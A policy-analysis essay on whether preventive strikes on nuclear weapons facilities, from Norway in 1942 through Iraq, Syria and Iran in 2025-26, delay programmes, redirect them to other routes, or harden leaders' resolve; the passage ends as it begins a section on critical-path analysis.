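# Do Strikes on Weapons Facilities Delay a Programme or Redirect It?

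## What a strike can destroy, and how delay is counted

In a preventive strike on a weapons facility, one state uses bombing, sabotage or computer code to try to stop or slow another state's work on a weapon. Most of the known cases concern nuclear weapons. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Israeli aircraft bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium plants in June 2025. Researchers disagree about what these attacks achieve. Some think that destroying a facility delays a programme by years. Others think that it pushes the target onto a different technical path or makes its leaders try harder, and still others think that the effect depends on which part of the programme is hit. The disagreement now extends beyond nuclear weapons, because some strategists propose that states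 threaten to sabotage the data centres and chips a rival uses to train AI systems.

A government that strikes a weapons facility mostly gains time, and the risks it takes can be large. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that American officials held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because they thought the military toll would be too high. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer asks, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" A delay of ten years might outlast the regime that wanted the bomb, but six months is useful only if the attacker knows what to do with the time or is ready to strike again.

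Even the length of the delay is hard to agree on. Davenport (2025) reported in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that President Trump claimed the June 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's programme, while early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, suggested a setback of perhaps a few months. These accounts differ partly over the damage itself and partly because people are counting different things.

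### From ore to weapon

A nuclear weapons programme consists of the people, sites, materials and decisions through which a state works towards a bomb. The work is a series of linked steps. The state must obtain fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, by one of two routes. It must also design a device that sets off the reaction, make and assemble the parts, and fit the result to a missile or aircraft.

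The uranium route starts at a mine. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride gas. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, and gas centrifuges do this by spinning the gas at high speed. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%, known as weapons-grade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for American legislators.

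The work of enrichment is not proportional to these percentages. In natural uranium, about 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. If a plant could remove the other atoms without losing any of those 7, it would have to remove about 988 to reach 60%, and only 4 more to reach 90%. A state that holds uranium at 60% has therefore already done nearly all of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%.

The plutonium route requires a reactor, where some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Reactors that use heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium, so a state on this route can skip enrichment. They also produce plutonium easily, which is why Reuters (2025) described Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab, near Arak, as a proliferation risk.

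Either material must then be built into a weapon. American officials and the IAEA believe that until 2003 Iran was working on an implosion device, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes the core evenly until a chain reaction can sustain itself. Engineers have to cast and machine the metal core and build a detonation system precise enough to fire the shell. Iran meant its device for the Shahab-3 ballistic missile, which limited its size and weight. Specialists can do much of this work in ordinary workshops, long before they have any fissile material.

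### What bombs and saboteurs can reach

News reports usually name the site a strike hit, but some things at a site are much harder to replace than others.

Buildings are the easiest part of a weapons programme to see from a satellite. Israel's attack of 13 June 2025 left the above-ground plant at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment complex, "functionally destroyed", according to the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi (quoted in AP, *Iran’s nuclear ambassador alleges that US-Israeli airstrikes targeted the Natanz enrichment facility*, 2026). Depth protects other buildings, such as the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies an estimated 260 feet under a mountain.

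An attack can destroy equipment without destroying the building around it. The Stuxnet computer virus, an American and Israeli operation, made centrifuges at Natanz spin out of control, and Iran had to replace at least a thousand of them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Replacement takes longer if the factory that makes the machines is also destroyed. The June 2025 strikes therefore also targeted a centrifuge manufacturing site at Karaj, which the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies satellite images of nuclear plants, examined after the attacks.

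Stock is what a programme has already produced, as opposed to its capacity to produce more. According to IAEA figures reported by Scientific American, Iran held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the June 2025 strikes, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Destroying every centrifuge would not remove any of it. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium lay under the rubble, but inspectors have been unable to check.

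Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists, whose experience, unlike equipment, cannot be ordered from a factory. But much of their knowledge survives because colleagues share it or it is written down. Estimates of how quickly Iran could produce enough material for a bomb give a rough measure of how much such knowledge matters. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium that would have kept it at least a year away from having that much material. The Congressional Research Service reports that State Department officials later judged that a return to the same limits would give less than a year, because Iranians had meanwhile learnt to run better centrifuges.

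The remaining target is supply from abroad. France supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor, and North Korea helped Syria build a reactor. An attacker can intercept shipments, as happened with technology bound for Iraq, or hope that suppliers will refuse to replace what was destroyed. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this refusal most hurts states new to the technology, since a state that has mastered it can rebuild more on its own.

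### Delay against a counterfactual

Delay is the difference between the date a programme reaches a stated goal after a strike and the date it would have reached that goal without one. The second date is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, so every figure for delay includes a guess about it.

The time it takes to rebuild a plant is a poor measure of how long a strike delays a bomb. In a hypothetical case, a state's enrichment plant needs one more year of running at the start of 2028 to make enough material for a bomb. The state's engineers will not have a working device until 2031, so the first bomb would appear then. A neighbour destroys the plant. The state takes three years to rebuild it and another year to make the missing material, so the first bomb is delayed by one year, to the start of 2032.

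The delay may also be longer than the first repair if the rebuilt plant never works as well as the old one, or if the attacker returns. Israel hit the heavy-water plant at Khondab in June 2025 and again in March 2026, after its military intelligence had detected repair work, according to JNS's *IAEA*. But if the leaders in the invented case would have cancelled the project in 2029 for their own reasons, the strike gained nothing, however much it destroyed.

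An estimate of delay also needs to specify the programme's goal. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% would bring it much closer to a first bomb but not to a fiftieth, so losing its enrichment plants could delay a first bomb only briefly and a fiftieth for a very long time.

### Breakout time and time to a weapon

Published estimates often use breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. This excludes designing and building the bomb, so breakout time has at times been much shorter than the time needed to make a weapon. Under the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce the material. American intelligence estimated that the other steps would also take about a year and assumed that Iran could do both at once, which gave a total of about a year. By March 2022 the estimate for the material had fallen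 to as little as one week, but that April a State Department official still put the other steps at roughly a year. On those figures, the total time to a weapon had hardly changed.

Bombing centrifuges may lengthen breakout time many times over but add little to the time needed to build a weapon, if designing the weapon still takes longer than enriching the uranium.

Writers mix the two measures even within one article. Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*, a summary of Reuters reporting from May 2026, initially gives three to six months as the time Iran had needed before June 2025 to produce fissile material. The Reuters passage it quotes later gives the same period for both producing the uranium and building the bomb. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in May 2025 that producing the material alone would take "probably less than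 one week".

Breakout time became popular largely for its use in diplomacy, not as a measure of what strikes achieve. An American official told the Congressional Research Service that it had helped to structure the negotiations with Iran and build political support for the agreement. The measure assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government long thought Iran more likely to use covert ones. A strike on declared plants can therefore change the published breakout time a great deal without affecting the covert plants that worried American analysts most.

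Estimates of the time to a weapon can also mislead, because they are usually conditional. American intelligence had concluded in 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, so there was no expected date for a strike to push back. Analysts were estimating how long Iran would take if its leaders decided to build one. After June 2025 they put this at up to a year, and the estimate was still the same in May 2026, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026). In such an estimate, "set back by months" means that a bomb would take months longer to build once Iran's leaders decided to go ahead.

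### Four possible outcomes

A strike can lead to delay, substitution, acceleration or abandonment. Delay means the programme reaches its goal later than it otherwise would. Substitution means the state replaces what it lost with other equipment, another site or the other route to fissile material. Acceleration means the attack persuades leaders to commit more money and people, and they reach the goal sooner. Abandonment means the state gives up the programme.

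Real programmes can show several of these at once. A state might lose two years on plutonium, move to uranium and triple its staff, and only the net change in its completion date counts as delay. With enough extra effort the delay becomes negative, meaning that the programme finishes sooner than it would have without the strike. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect depends largely on how advanced the programme is. States with little infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and stop, while states that can already make fissile material, but whose leaders have not agreed to build a bomb, may decide to build one. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support a much stronger claim.

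### Attacks on nuclear facilities since 1942

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The main ones follow, along with Iraq's missile attacks on Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, and the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Route hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, Allied aircraft, Norwegian saboteurs | Norsk Hydro heavy-water plant and a ferry carrying its product, Norway | Plutonium |
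| September 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Plutonium |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Plutonium |
| From March 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, under construction, Iran | Power reactor |
| 1991 | United States | Tuwaitha research centre and other sites, Iraq | Mixed |
| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona nuclear complex, Israel | Plutonium |
| January 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Uranium |
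| December 1998 | United States, Britain | Plant housing machine tools for centrifuges, Iraq | Uranium |
| September 2007 | Israel | al Kibar reactor, Syria | Plutonium |
| June 2025 | Israel | Natanz, Khondab and other sites, Iran | Both |
| June 2025 | United States | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Uranium |
| March 2026 | Israel | Khondab heavy-water plant and Ardakan yellowcake plant, Iran | Both |
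| July 2026 | United States (as Iran reports) | Darkhovin power plant, under construction, Iran | Power reactor |

The last column records what a facility could have contributed, which is not always what its owner wanted from it. Bushehr was a civilian project with West German help, and Osirak was under IAEA inspection. The entries for 2026 rest on thinner evidence than the older ones. The July entry comes from an Iranian complaint to the IAEA, reported in Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). The table omits a further attack on Natanz that Iran alleged at the start of March 2026. AsiaOne's *No sign Iran's nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* reported Grossi's statement that satellite images showed nothing comparable to the previous June.

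Governments have also planned or considered strikes that they did not carry out. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and cancelled it at the last minute, and the Kennedy administration considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs against Chinese plants. These cases affect how the table should be read, because attackers may choose targets that look vulnerable. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility on which the rest depended, and neither was about to build a bomb. If that is why Israel struck them, the results will make strikes in general look more effective than they are. Fuhrmann is cautious on this point because, in his statistical work with Sarah Kreps, many of the factors that should influence an attacker were insignificant.

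## The view that destruction buys lasting delay

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister in 1981, gave this view its best-known political form. Days after Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, he faced criticism from abroad, including from President Reagan. *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (Berenji, 2025) quotes his reply, "we shall defend our people with all the means at our disposal". The policy became known as the Begin doctrine. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) describes it as a commitment not to tolerate nuclear weapons in the hands of Israel's implacable enemies and to do whatever Israel can to prevent this. The doctrine does not specify how long a strike delays a programme. It implies that Israel will strike again if the threat returns, so even a temporary delay is worth having if Israel can find and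 reach the next plant.

Amos Yadlin went further, writing in a 2012 newspaper article about attacking Iran that after the two raids "the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programs were never fully resumed". He was a pilot in the 1981 raid, according to Small Wars Journal, and headed Israel's military intelligence when it discovered Syria's reactor. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls his claim deeply misleading at best, because Iraq expanded a secret programme in the years after 1981. Nobody has produced similar evidence about Syria, so Yadlin's claim is much easier to defend there.

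The political scientist Matthew Kroenig applied similar reasoning to Iran in *Time to Attack Iran*, a 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article. He argued that a limited American air campaign against Iran's nuclear plants was the least bad option, since the alternative was living with a nuclear-armed Iran and trying to deter it. If that is the alternative, a strike doesn't have to end the programme to be worthwhile.

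David Albright, who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, bases his judgement on physical damage. Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) reports that he considers the strikes on Iran "very successful" technically, and that he thinks Iran would now need at least a year to try to build a weapon, with much less certainty of success. A programme that has lost its equipment and specialists may fail rather than finish late, and an estimate of delay in months or years leaves out the possibility of failure.

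### Why losing a plant might cost years

The argument starts with the fact that a reactor or an enrichment plant takes years and a great deal of money to build, and a state new to the technology may have only one. Suppose a reactor takes six years to build and an attacker destroys it after five. If the owner immediately starts again and works at the same speed, the replacement will be ready in year eleven instead of year six, a delay of five years. A strike after one year would have caused a delay of only one year. An attacker therefore gains the most by waiting until the plant is nearly finished. But waiting until the reactor is running is dangerous, because it then produces plutonium and bombing it can scatter radioactive material.

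The owner may be unable to start again at once. If it bought the plant abroad, the supplier has to agree to a second sale, and after a strike other governments may be watching. In his master's thesis, *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), US Air Force major Peter Ford considered this publicity one of the two main benefits of a preventive strike, along with the delay. Publicity can put pressure on a supplier that cares about its reputation or its trade, though it probably has less effect on one already under sanctions.

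A state that cannot replace its plant may turn to the other route to fissile material. People who hold this view expect that route to be slower, because the state presumably chose its best option first and now needs different equipment and skills. This seems to me the weakest step in their argument.

A state may have chosen its first route only because a supplier offered it, or its engineers may already have been exploring a second one.

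Delays can also add up. In the example above, a second strike in year ten would push completion to year sixteen, for a total gain of ten years. This works only if the attacker can find each new plant in time and destroy it. Ford doubted that it could. He estimated that the Osirak raid gained Israel at least five to ten years, but expected later strikes to gain less, because other states had learnt to bury, duplicate and hide their plants.

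The last step in the argument is that time has value in itself. Braut-Hegghammer asks "to what end?", which suggests that an attacker needs a plan for the years it gains. Supporters of strikes can reply that leaders die, regimes fall and governments lose interest in weapons, whether or not the attacker has a plan. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one of these events ends the programme. The chance is about 10% over a two-year delay and about 40% over ten years. But this assumes that the strike leaves the leaders' motives unchanged. If being bombed makes them so determined that the yearly chance falls to 1%, the chance over a ten-year delay is slightly less than 10%, about the same as over two years at the original rate.

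### Al Kibar, 2007

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, is the best case for this view. It was gas-cooled and used graphite to slow neutrons, which allows natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. According to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, it could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The builders modelled it on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and added outer walls to hide the resemblance.

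Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026) reconstructs how Israel found Syria's reactor. Work had been under way since the early 2000s, but Yadlin put Israel's knowledge of Syria's nuclear activity in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". In March 2007 Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, and copied photographs of the reactor's interior from his computer. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site, but Bush preferred diplomacy. Israeli intelligence thought the reactor was about two months from starting up, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on the night of 5 September.

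Yadlin said the planners concentrated on the main reactor building because any uranium Syria held would lose its value once the reactor was gone.

American officials told Congress in April 2008 that they had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only medium confidence that North Korea had helped to build it. They were even less sure that it was meant for weapons, because they had no evidence of a plant to separate the plutonium. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre has since said that North Korea provided the most important part of the design, expertise and technical help, while Syria provided the site, security and infrastructure.

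Syrian President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the site was a military building and that "we are not interested in any nuclear activity" (Al-Bab, 2026). By the time IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syrian crews had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the ruins and put up a new building on top. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused further access, and in May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. The following month, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its obligations.

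The investigation then made little progress for more than a decade. In 2024 Assad's government allowed inspectors to take samples at three related locations, and Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that the samples contained uranium of human origin. Rebels overthrew Assad that December. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store, where inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, according to Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

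The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including some 55 tonnes of fuel rods. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes the IAEA's confidential report of 1 September, which confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor and had a plant to make its fuel. The IAEA also linked one location to "planned reprocessing activities" (separating plutonium). Grossi said a few days later that the reactor had been "almost completed", which fits the Israeli estimate, but he did not say how soon it could have started.

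There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the raid left several research and storage sites, which were mostly inactive. Stricker and Sharawi, who favour the strike, say in *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (2026) that Syria now has no known ability to convert uranium, enrich it or make reactor fuel.

Yadlin's judgement about the uranium has held up fairly well. The fuel survived for 19 years, and nobody is known to have used it. But Israel still worried about leftover material. After Assad fell, its forces bombed the entrances to a store called Site 99, and its officials later threatened to bomb it again. According to Axios, the material there cannot be used in a nuclear weapon but could be used in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

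### How much of the delay came from the strike

More than seventeen years passed between the raid and Assad's fall, but the raid did not cause all of that delay. If Syria had started a replacement immediately and built it at the same pace as the first, it would have been ready in about 2012 at the earliest. Civil war had begun in 2011, and Islamic State captured the Al Kibar site in 2015. The strike may therefore have needed to delay Syria by only about five years before the war made a reactor in that area impractical.

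Supporters can fairly say that this is how gaining time is supposed to work, since Israel did not need to foresee the war to benefit from it. According to a summary in Daily Alert (2018), Yadlin also argued that year that without the raid, Islamic State "could definitely have gained access to fissile material". "Definitely" is too strong, because used reactor fuel is so radioactive that thieves could not handle it directly, and Assad's forces might have moved any separated plutonium before they lost the area. Even so, a reactor full of used fuel in Islamic State territory would have been a serious danger.

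It is harder to say how much the raid delayed a Syrian bomb. Syria also needed a separation plant and a working weapon design, and no public evidence shows that it had either. If the separation plant was still years away, Syria might have had to wait for it anyway, and losing the reactor would then have delayed a first bomb by less than the time needed to rebuild the reactor. Syria's aims are also uncertain. In *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, Murphy (2026) reports that Grossi called this type of reactor very efficient at making material for weapons but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

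The lack of a second reactor is also weak evidence that Assad gave up. He had about three and a half years between the raid and the start of the war, too little time to finish another reactor at the earlier pace. In August 2008 an Israeli sniper killed Mohammed Suleiman, the general whom Israel held responsible for the reactor project, and his death may explain some of the later inactivity. Outsiders might also have missed smaller efforts, since the uranium store stayed hidden from inspectors until 2026. After the IAEA's report, Albright's institute said that information was still missing about the full scope of the project and North Korea's part in it (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

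Al Kibar does count against Ford's 2004 prediction that a bombed state was likely to restart its weapons programme "as soon as it clears the rubble". Syria cleared the rubble within months and is not known to have restarted its programme. A strike does not always provoke a larger effort, at least not one that outsiders can detect.

Syria's dependence on North Korea may be much of the reason it did not rebuild. Syria could make fuel at home, which outsiders had not established in 2008, but it had relied on a foreign design and foreign expertise for the reactor. However, American officials said in April 2008 that they had information that North Korean help continued after the raid. If they were right, the loss of a supplier cannot be the whole explanation, and Assad may have decided that building another reactor would only lead to another raid.

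## The view that a strike redirects the programme

After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq, apparently unlike Syria, turned to enriching uranium in secret. Critics of preventive strikes have based most of their case on that decision. Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have hastened it. Richard Betts wrote in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that there was "no evidence" of any delay. Braut-Hegghammer, who used newer Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route but also set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed.

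Her version is the hardest to answer, because it grants the attackers part of what they claim. Reiter and Betts argue partly that Osirak was a poor target. Betts points out that Iraq had made no move towards the plant it would have needed to separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Someone who accepts this can still favour bombing a better target. The broader argument, that even a well-chosen strike sends a programme elsewhere, depends on four claims:

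- The people who built the plant still know how to build one.
- Another route to the weapon is usually open.
- The state will disperse, bury and hide its new plants, so the attacker will see less.
- The attack strengthens the officials who want the weapon.

### Knowledge after the plant has gone

If the builders' knowledge survives a strike, they should rebuild the plant faster than they first built it, given the same money and parts. If rebuilding takes just as long, either they have lost some of that knowledge or a lack of knowledge did not slow the first build.

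The main reply comes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They were writing about disarmament, not air strikes. They thought the world could in a sense "uninvent" the bomb, because much of the knowledge needed to build one is tacit. People learn it by doing the work, often beside someone who already knows how, and cannot fully write it down.

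A longer version of the argument, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, starts with Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory. The first plans, in 1942, were for about forty people, because the physicists expected the bomb to be fairly easy to build once they had the plutonium or uranium. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000. The laboratory had to learn how to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles, shape plutonium and fire many detonators at almost the same instant.

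Later programmes started with far more information but went no faster. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet engineers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos and still needed five years. Its engineers never cast the explosive blocks to exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with plastic tape. Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's files, but its first two test bombs failed, although its scientists had deliberately chosen new designs.

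MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models left out important physics, and that they relied on judgement built up over years of testing. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), estimates that training such a designer takes roughly ten years, and that the United States had only about fifty of them even at the height of the Cold War.

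A state could therefore lose knowledge even if it kept all its documents. But MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a break of perhaps two generations, long enough for experienced people to die without training successors. A programme that resumes a year or two after an air raid may still have most of its staff. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Nick Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and bombing one plant does not dismantle that system. The historical evidence is also mainly about designing and making the bomb itself, whereas air strikes have mostly hit plants connected with the fissile material.

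The importance of tacit knowledge strengthens the case for strikes more when the state has to switch to a different route to a weapon. Experience of running a reactor is of limited use in building centrifuges, so the state has to learn a new craft by trial and error. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras abroad, but in 1991 it still had too few skilled people to enrich uranium on the necessary scale.

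MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that everyone now knows a bomb is possible, which scientists in early programmes did not. They also concede that a civil nuclear industry and ordinary military work on explosives can supply many of the skills, and that a state that wants only a crude device may need fewer of them. Dennis is probably about right to conclude that a state without this tacit knowledge will fail more often, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. Killing scientists, as Israel has done in Iran, attacks tacit knowledge more directly than bombing a plant does.

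### Another route, and the case of North Korea

A strike redirects a programme only if the state has a second route it can pursue, and starts or greatly expands work on that route because the strike closed the first. If the state was already working on both and continues the second much as before, the strike has removed one route without redirecting the programme.

Even a clear switch of route does not settle who is right. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the Osirak raid Reiter answers at length, thought Iraq's move to enrichment showed that the raid had worked, because enrichment gave Iraq problems it could not solve. He and Reiter agree that Iraq switched but disagree about how much sooner, if at all, the old route would have led to a bomb.

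North Korea is a useful comparison because nobody bombed its nuclear facilities. It froze those at Yongbyon and Taechon under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, as the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* records. In return it was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The deal did not specifically mention enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had a programme to enrich uranium for weapons and that North Korean officials had admitted this to an American delegation (NTI chronology). The simplest account is that North Korea turned to uranium after the deal closed off its plutonium production.

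However, some evidence suggests that North Korea was interested in enrichment before the freeze. The Congressional Research Service (2003) mentioned reports that Pakistan had exported equipment to North Korea from the mid-1980s, almost a decade before the freeze, though it said that the start of their nuclear cooperation was hard to pinpoint. Catherine Dill's *North Korean Uranium Conversion* begins its history of uranium conversion in 1983. This is weaker evidence, because a state also has to process uranium chemically to make reactor fuel.

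Pakistan and North Korea gained a strong motive to trade in the mid-1990s. Pakistan was short of cash at about the time it probably had to pay for North Korean missiles. It could offer enrichment technology instead, which would let North Korea bypass the 1994 deal and would be difficult to detect, as the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* explains.

Accounts of what followed conflict. According to Rediff's 2009 summary of a Washington Post report, A.Q. Khan, the scientist who led Pakistan's enrichment work, said that North Korea might have had 3,000 or more centrifuges by 2002 and might have built a plant to make the gas for them as early as the 1990s. Olli Heinonen (2020), a former head of inspections at the IAEA, describes a "starter kit" of a couple of dozen centrifuges that Pakistan delivered in 2000 or 2002. North Korea still had years of development ahead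 at that point. A state that had just received a starter kit would not have had thousands of machines running, so either one account is badly wrong or there were earlier deliveries. *Did North Korea Cheat* also asks whether the United States had good evidence of weapons-grade enrichment, as opposed to enrichment to lower levels.

On a cautious reading, North Korea may have explored enrichment before 1994 but committed seriously to it only after the freeze. This partly supports the idea that a state turns to whatever route is left, but North Korea might have added enrichment anyway. The freeze also differed from a bombing because North Korea kept its plants and threatened in December 2002 to restart them.

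The example also complicates Braut-Hegghammer's argument. Her Belfer Center brief cites the Agreed Framework, from 1994 to 2000, as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. She can still be right if the plutonium North Korea did not make in those years mattered more than the centrifuges it was acquiring.

### Hidden plants

Critics expect a bombed state to hide its plants even more carefully, because it now has to avoid aircraft as well as inspectors. Reiter reports that after the 1981 raid the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse industrial sites and mask their heat from reconnaissance. It also showed them how to fit walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving the rest of the structure standing for quick repair. Like Ford, Reiter thinks other states learnt from the raid, and he names North Korea and Iran.

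The targeted state can also use the strike as cover. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and let inspectors confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq pursued its nuclear programme elsewhere. Braut-Hegghammer warns of a "false sense of security" after such attacks.

This claim is true if the attacker knows less about the programme after the strike than it would have known without it. Betts gives the example of the 1991 war, when coalition aircraft destroyed Iraq's known nuclear sites and inspectors then found a huge infrastructure that Western intelligence had missed. But finding hidden plants is not enough to establish the claim, because the state might have hidden them without a strike. Syria disguised the reactor at Al Kibar before anyone had bombed a Syrian plant, although it may have had the strike on Osirak in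 mind.

Secrecy also hinders the target. Carpenter and Grufman, summarising Braut-Hegghammer's research, note that it slowed Iraq's programme. The attacker may then face a slower programme that it cannot see, which leaves it worse off if it plans to find and bomb each new plant.

### Leaders who want the weapon

After an attack, officials who favour a weapon can argue that nobody would have dared to bomb a state that already had one. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) says the Osirak raid strengthened Iraq's belief that nuclear weapons were essential to its survival. Braut-Hegghammer adds that a state with an advanced programme has already spent heavily on it, and that influential people have an interest in rebuilding what they have lost.

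New orders, money or staff after an attack would support this view if earlier plans and other threats could not explain them. Iraq is a difficult test because it was also at war with Iran and because the critics disagree about what its leaders wanted before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability others have questioned. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq had no weapons programme until the raid triggered one. If Hamza's account is right, the raid may have strengthened Saddam's intention but did not create it.

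The effect also depends on what was holding the programme back. A strike can matter a great deal if it persuades undecided leaders to commit, but if they were already committed and short of engineers, greater determination will not quickly fix the shortage. Fear of another raid can also push leaders towards giving up, as Braut-Hegghammer acknowledges, and this may be part of what happened in Syria.

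### A different route or an earlier bomb

The weak version of this view is that the state loses some time and then takes another route to the weapon. The strong version is that the state gets the weapon sooner than it would have without the strike. Supporters of strikes can accept the weak version, since the delay may be all they wanted.

Suppose a state is ten years from a bomb when an attacker destroys its reactor, and the alternative route would take fifteen years at the same level of effort. The strike has delayed the bomb by five years if the state keeps working at the same pace. To get the bomb sooner than it would have without the strike, the state would have to work more than one and a half times as fast. If it doubled its pace, it would finish in seven and a half years, two and a half years early. But doubling the pace may take far more than double the budget, since new staff need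 training and some steps are hard to speed up.

If a state's leaders would never have built the weapon otherwise, any bomb that results from the attack is a loss for the attacker, however slowly it comes. Braut-Hegghammer makes largely this argument about Iraq. She thinks the raid left Iraq with a slower route to a bomb but a much more serious intention to build one. On her account, the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely, rather than hastening one that was already coming.

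Writers often fail to distinguish between a programme working harder and a programme getting closer to a bomb. Reiter wrote in 2005 that the attack "might have even accelerated" Iraq's programme, and Betts was similarly careful. Payne quotes the summary of a later book to which Reiter contributed a chapter. That summary dropped the hedge and described the raid as "accelerating Iraq’s drive to develop nuclear weapons". A drive can accelerate, in that more people work harder on it, while the date of the first bomb moves further away. Iraq never finished a bomb, so the date it would have finished one without the raid and the date it was on course to finish one afterwards are both estimates.

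## The view that the delay depends on what is hit

To estimate either date, an analyst needs a timetable of the programme's remaining steps, showing how long each takes and which can run at the same time. Some researchers think the argument about strikes should start with that timetable. In their view, nobody can say in general whether strikes delay a programme, because destroying one plant may delay it by several years while destroying another, just as large and expensive, may not delay it at all.

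Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like supply chains and building projects, have asked which steps in a programme an attacker should hit to cause the longest delay. Political scientists, working mostly separately, have compared past attacks to see which ones worked.

### Choosing which steps to delay

In any large project some steps have to wait for others. The longest chain of such steps, called the critical path, sets the finishing date. A step off the critical path has slack, which is the time it can slip without delaying the project.

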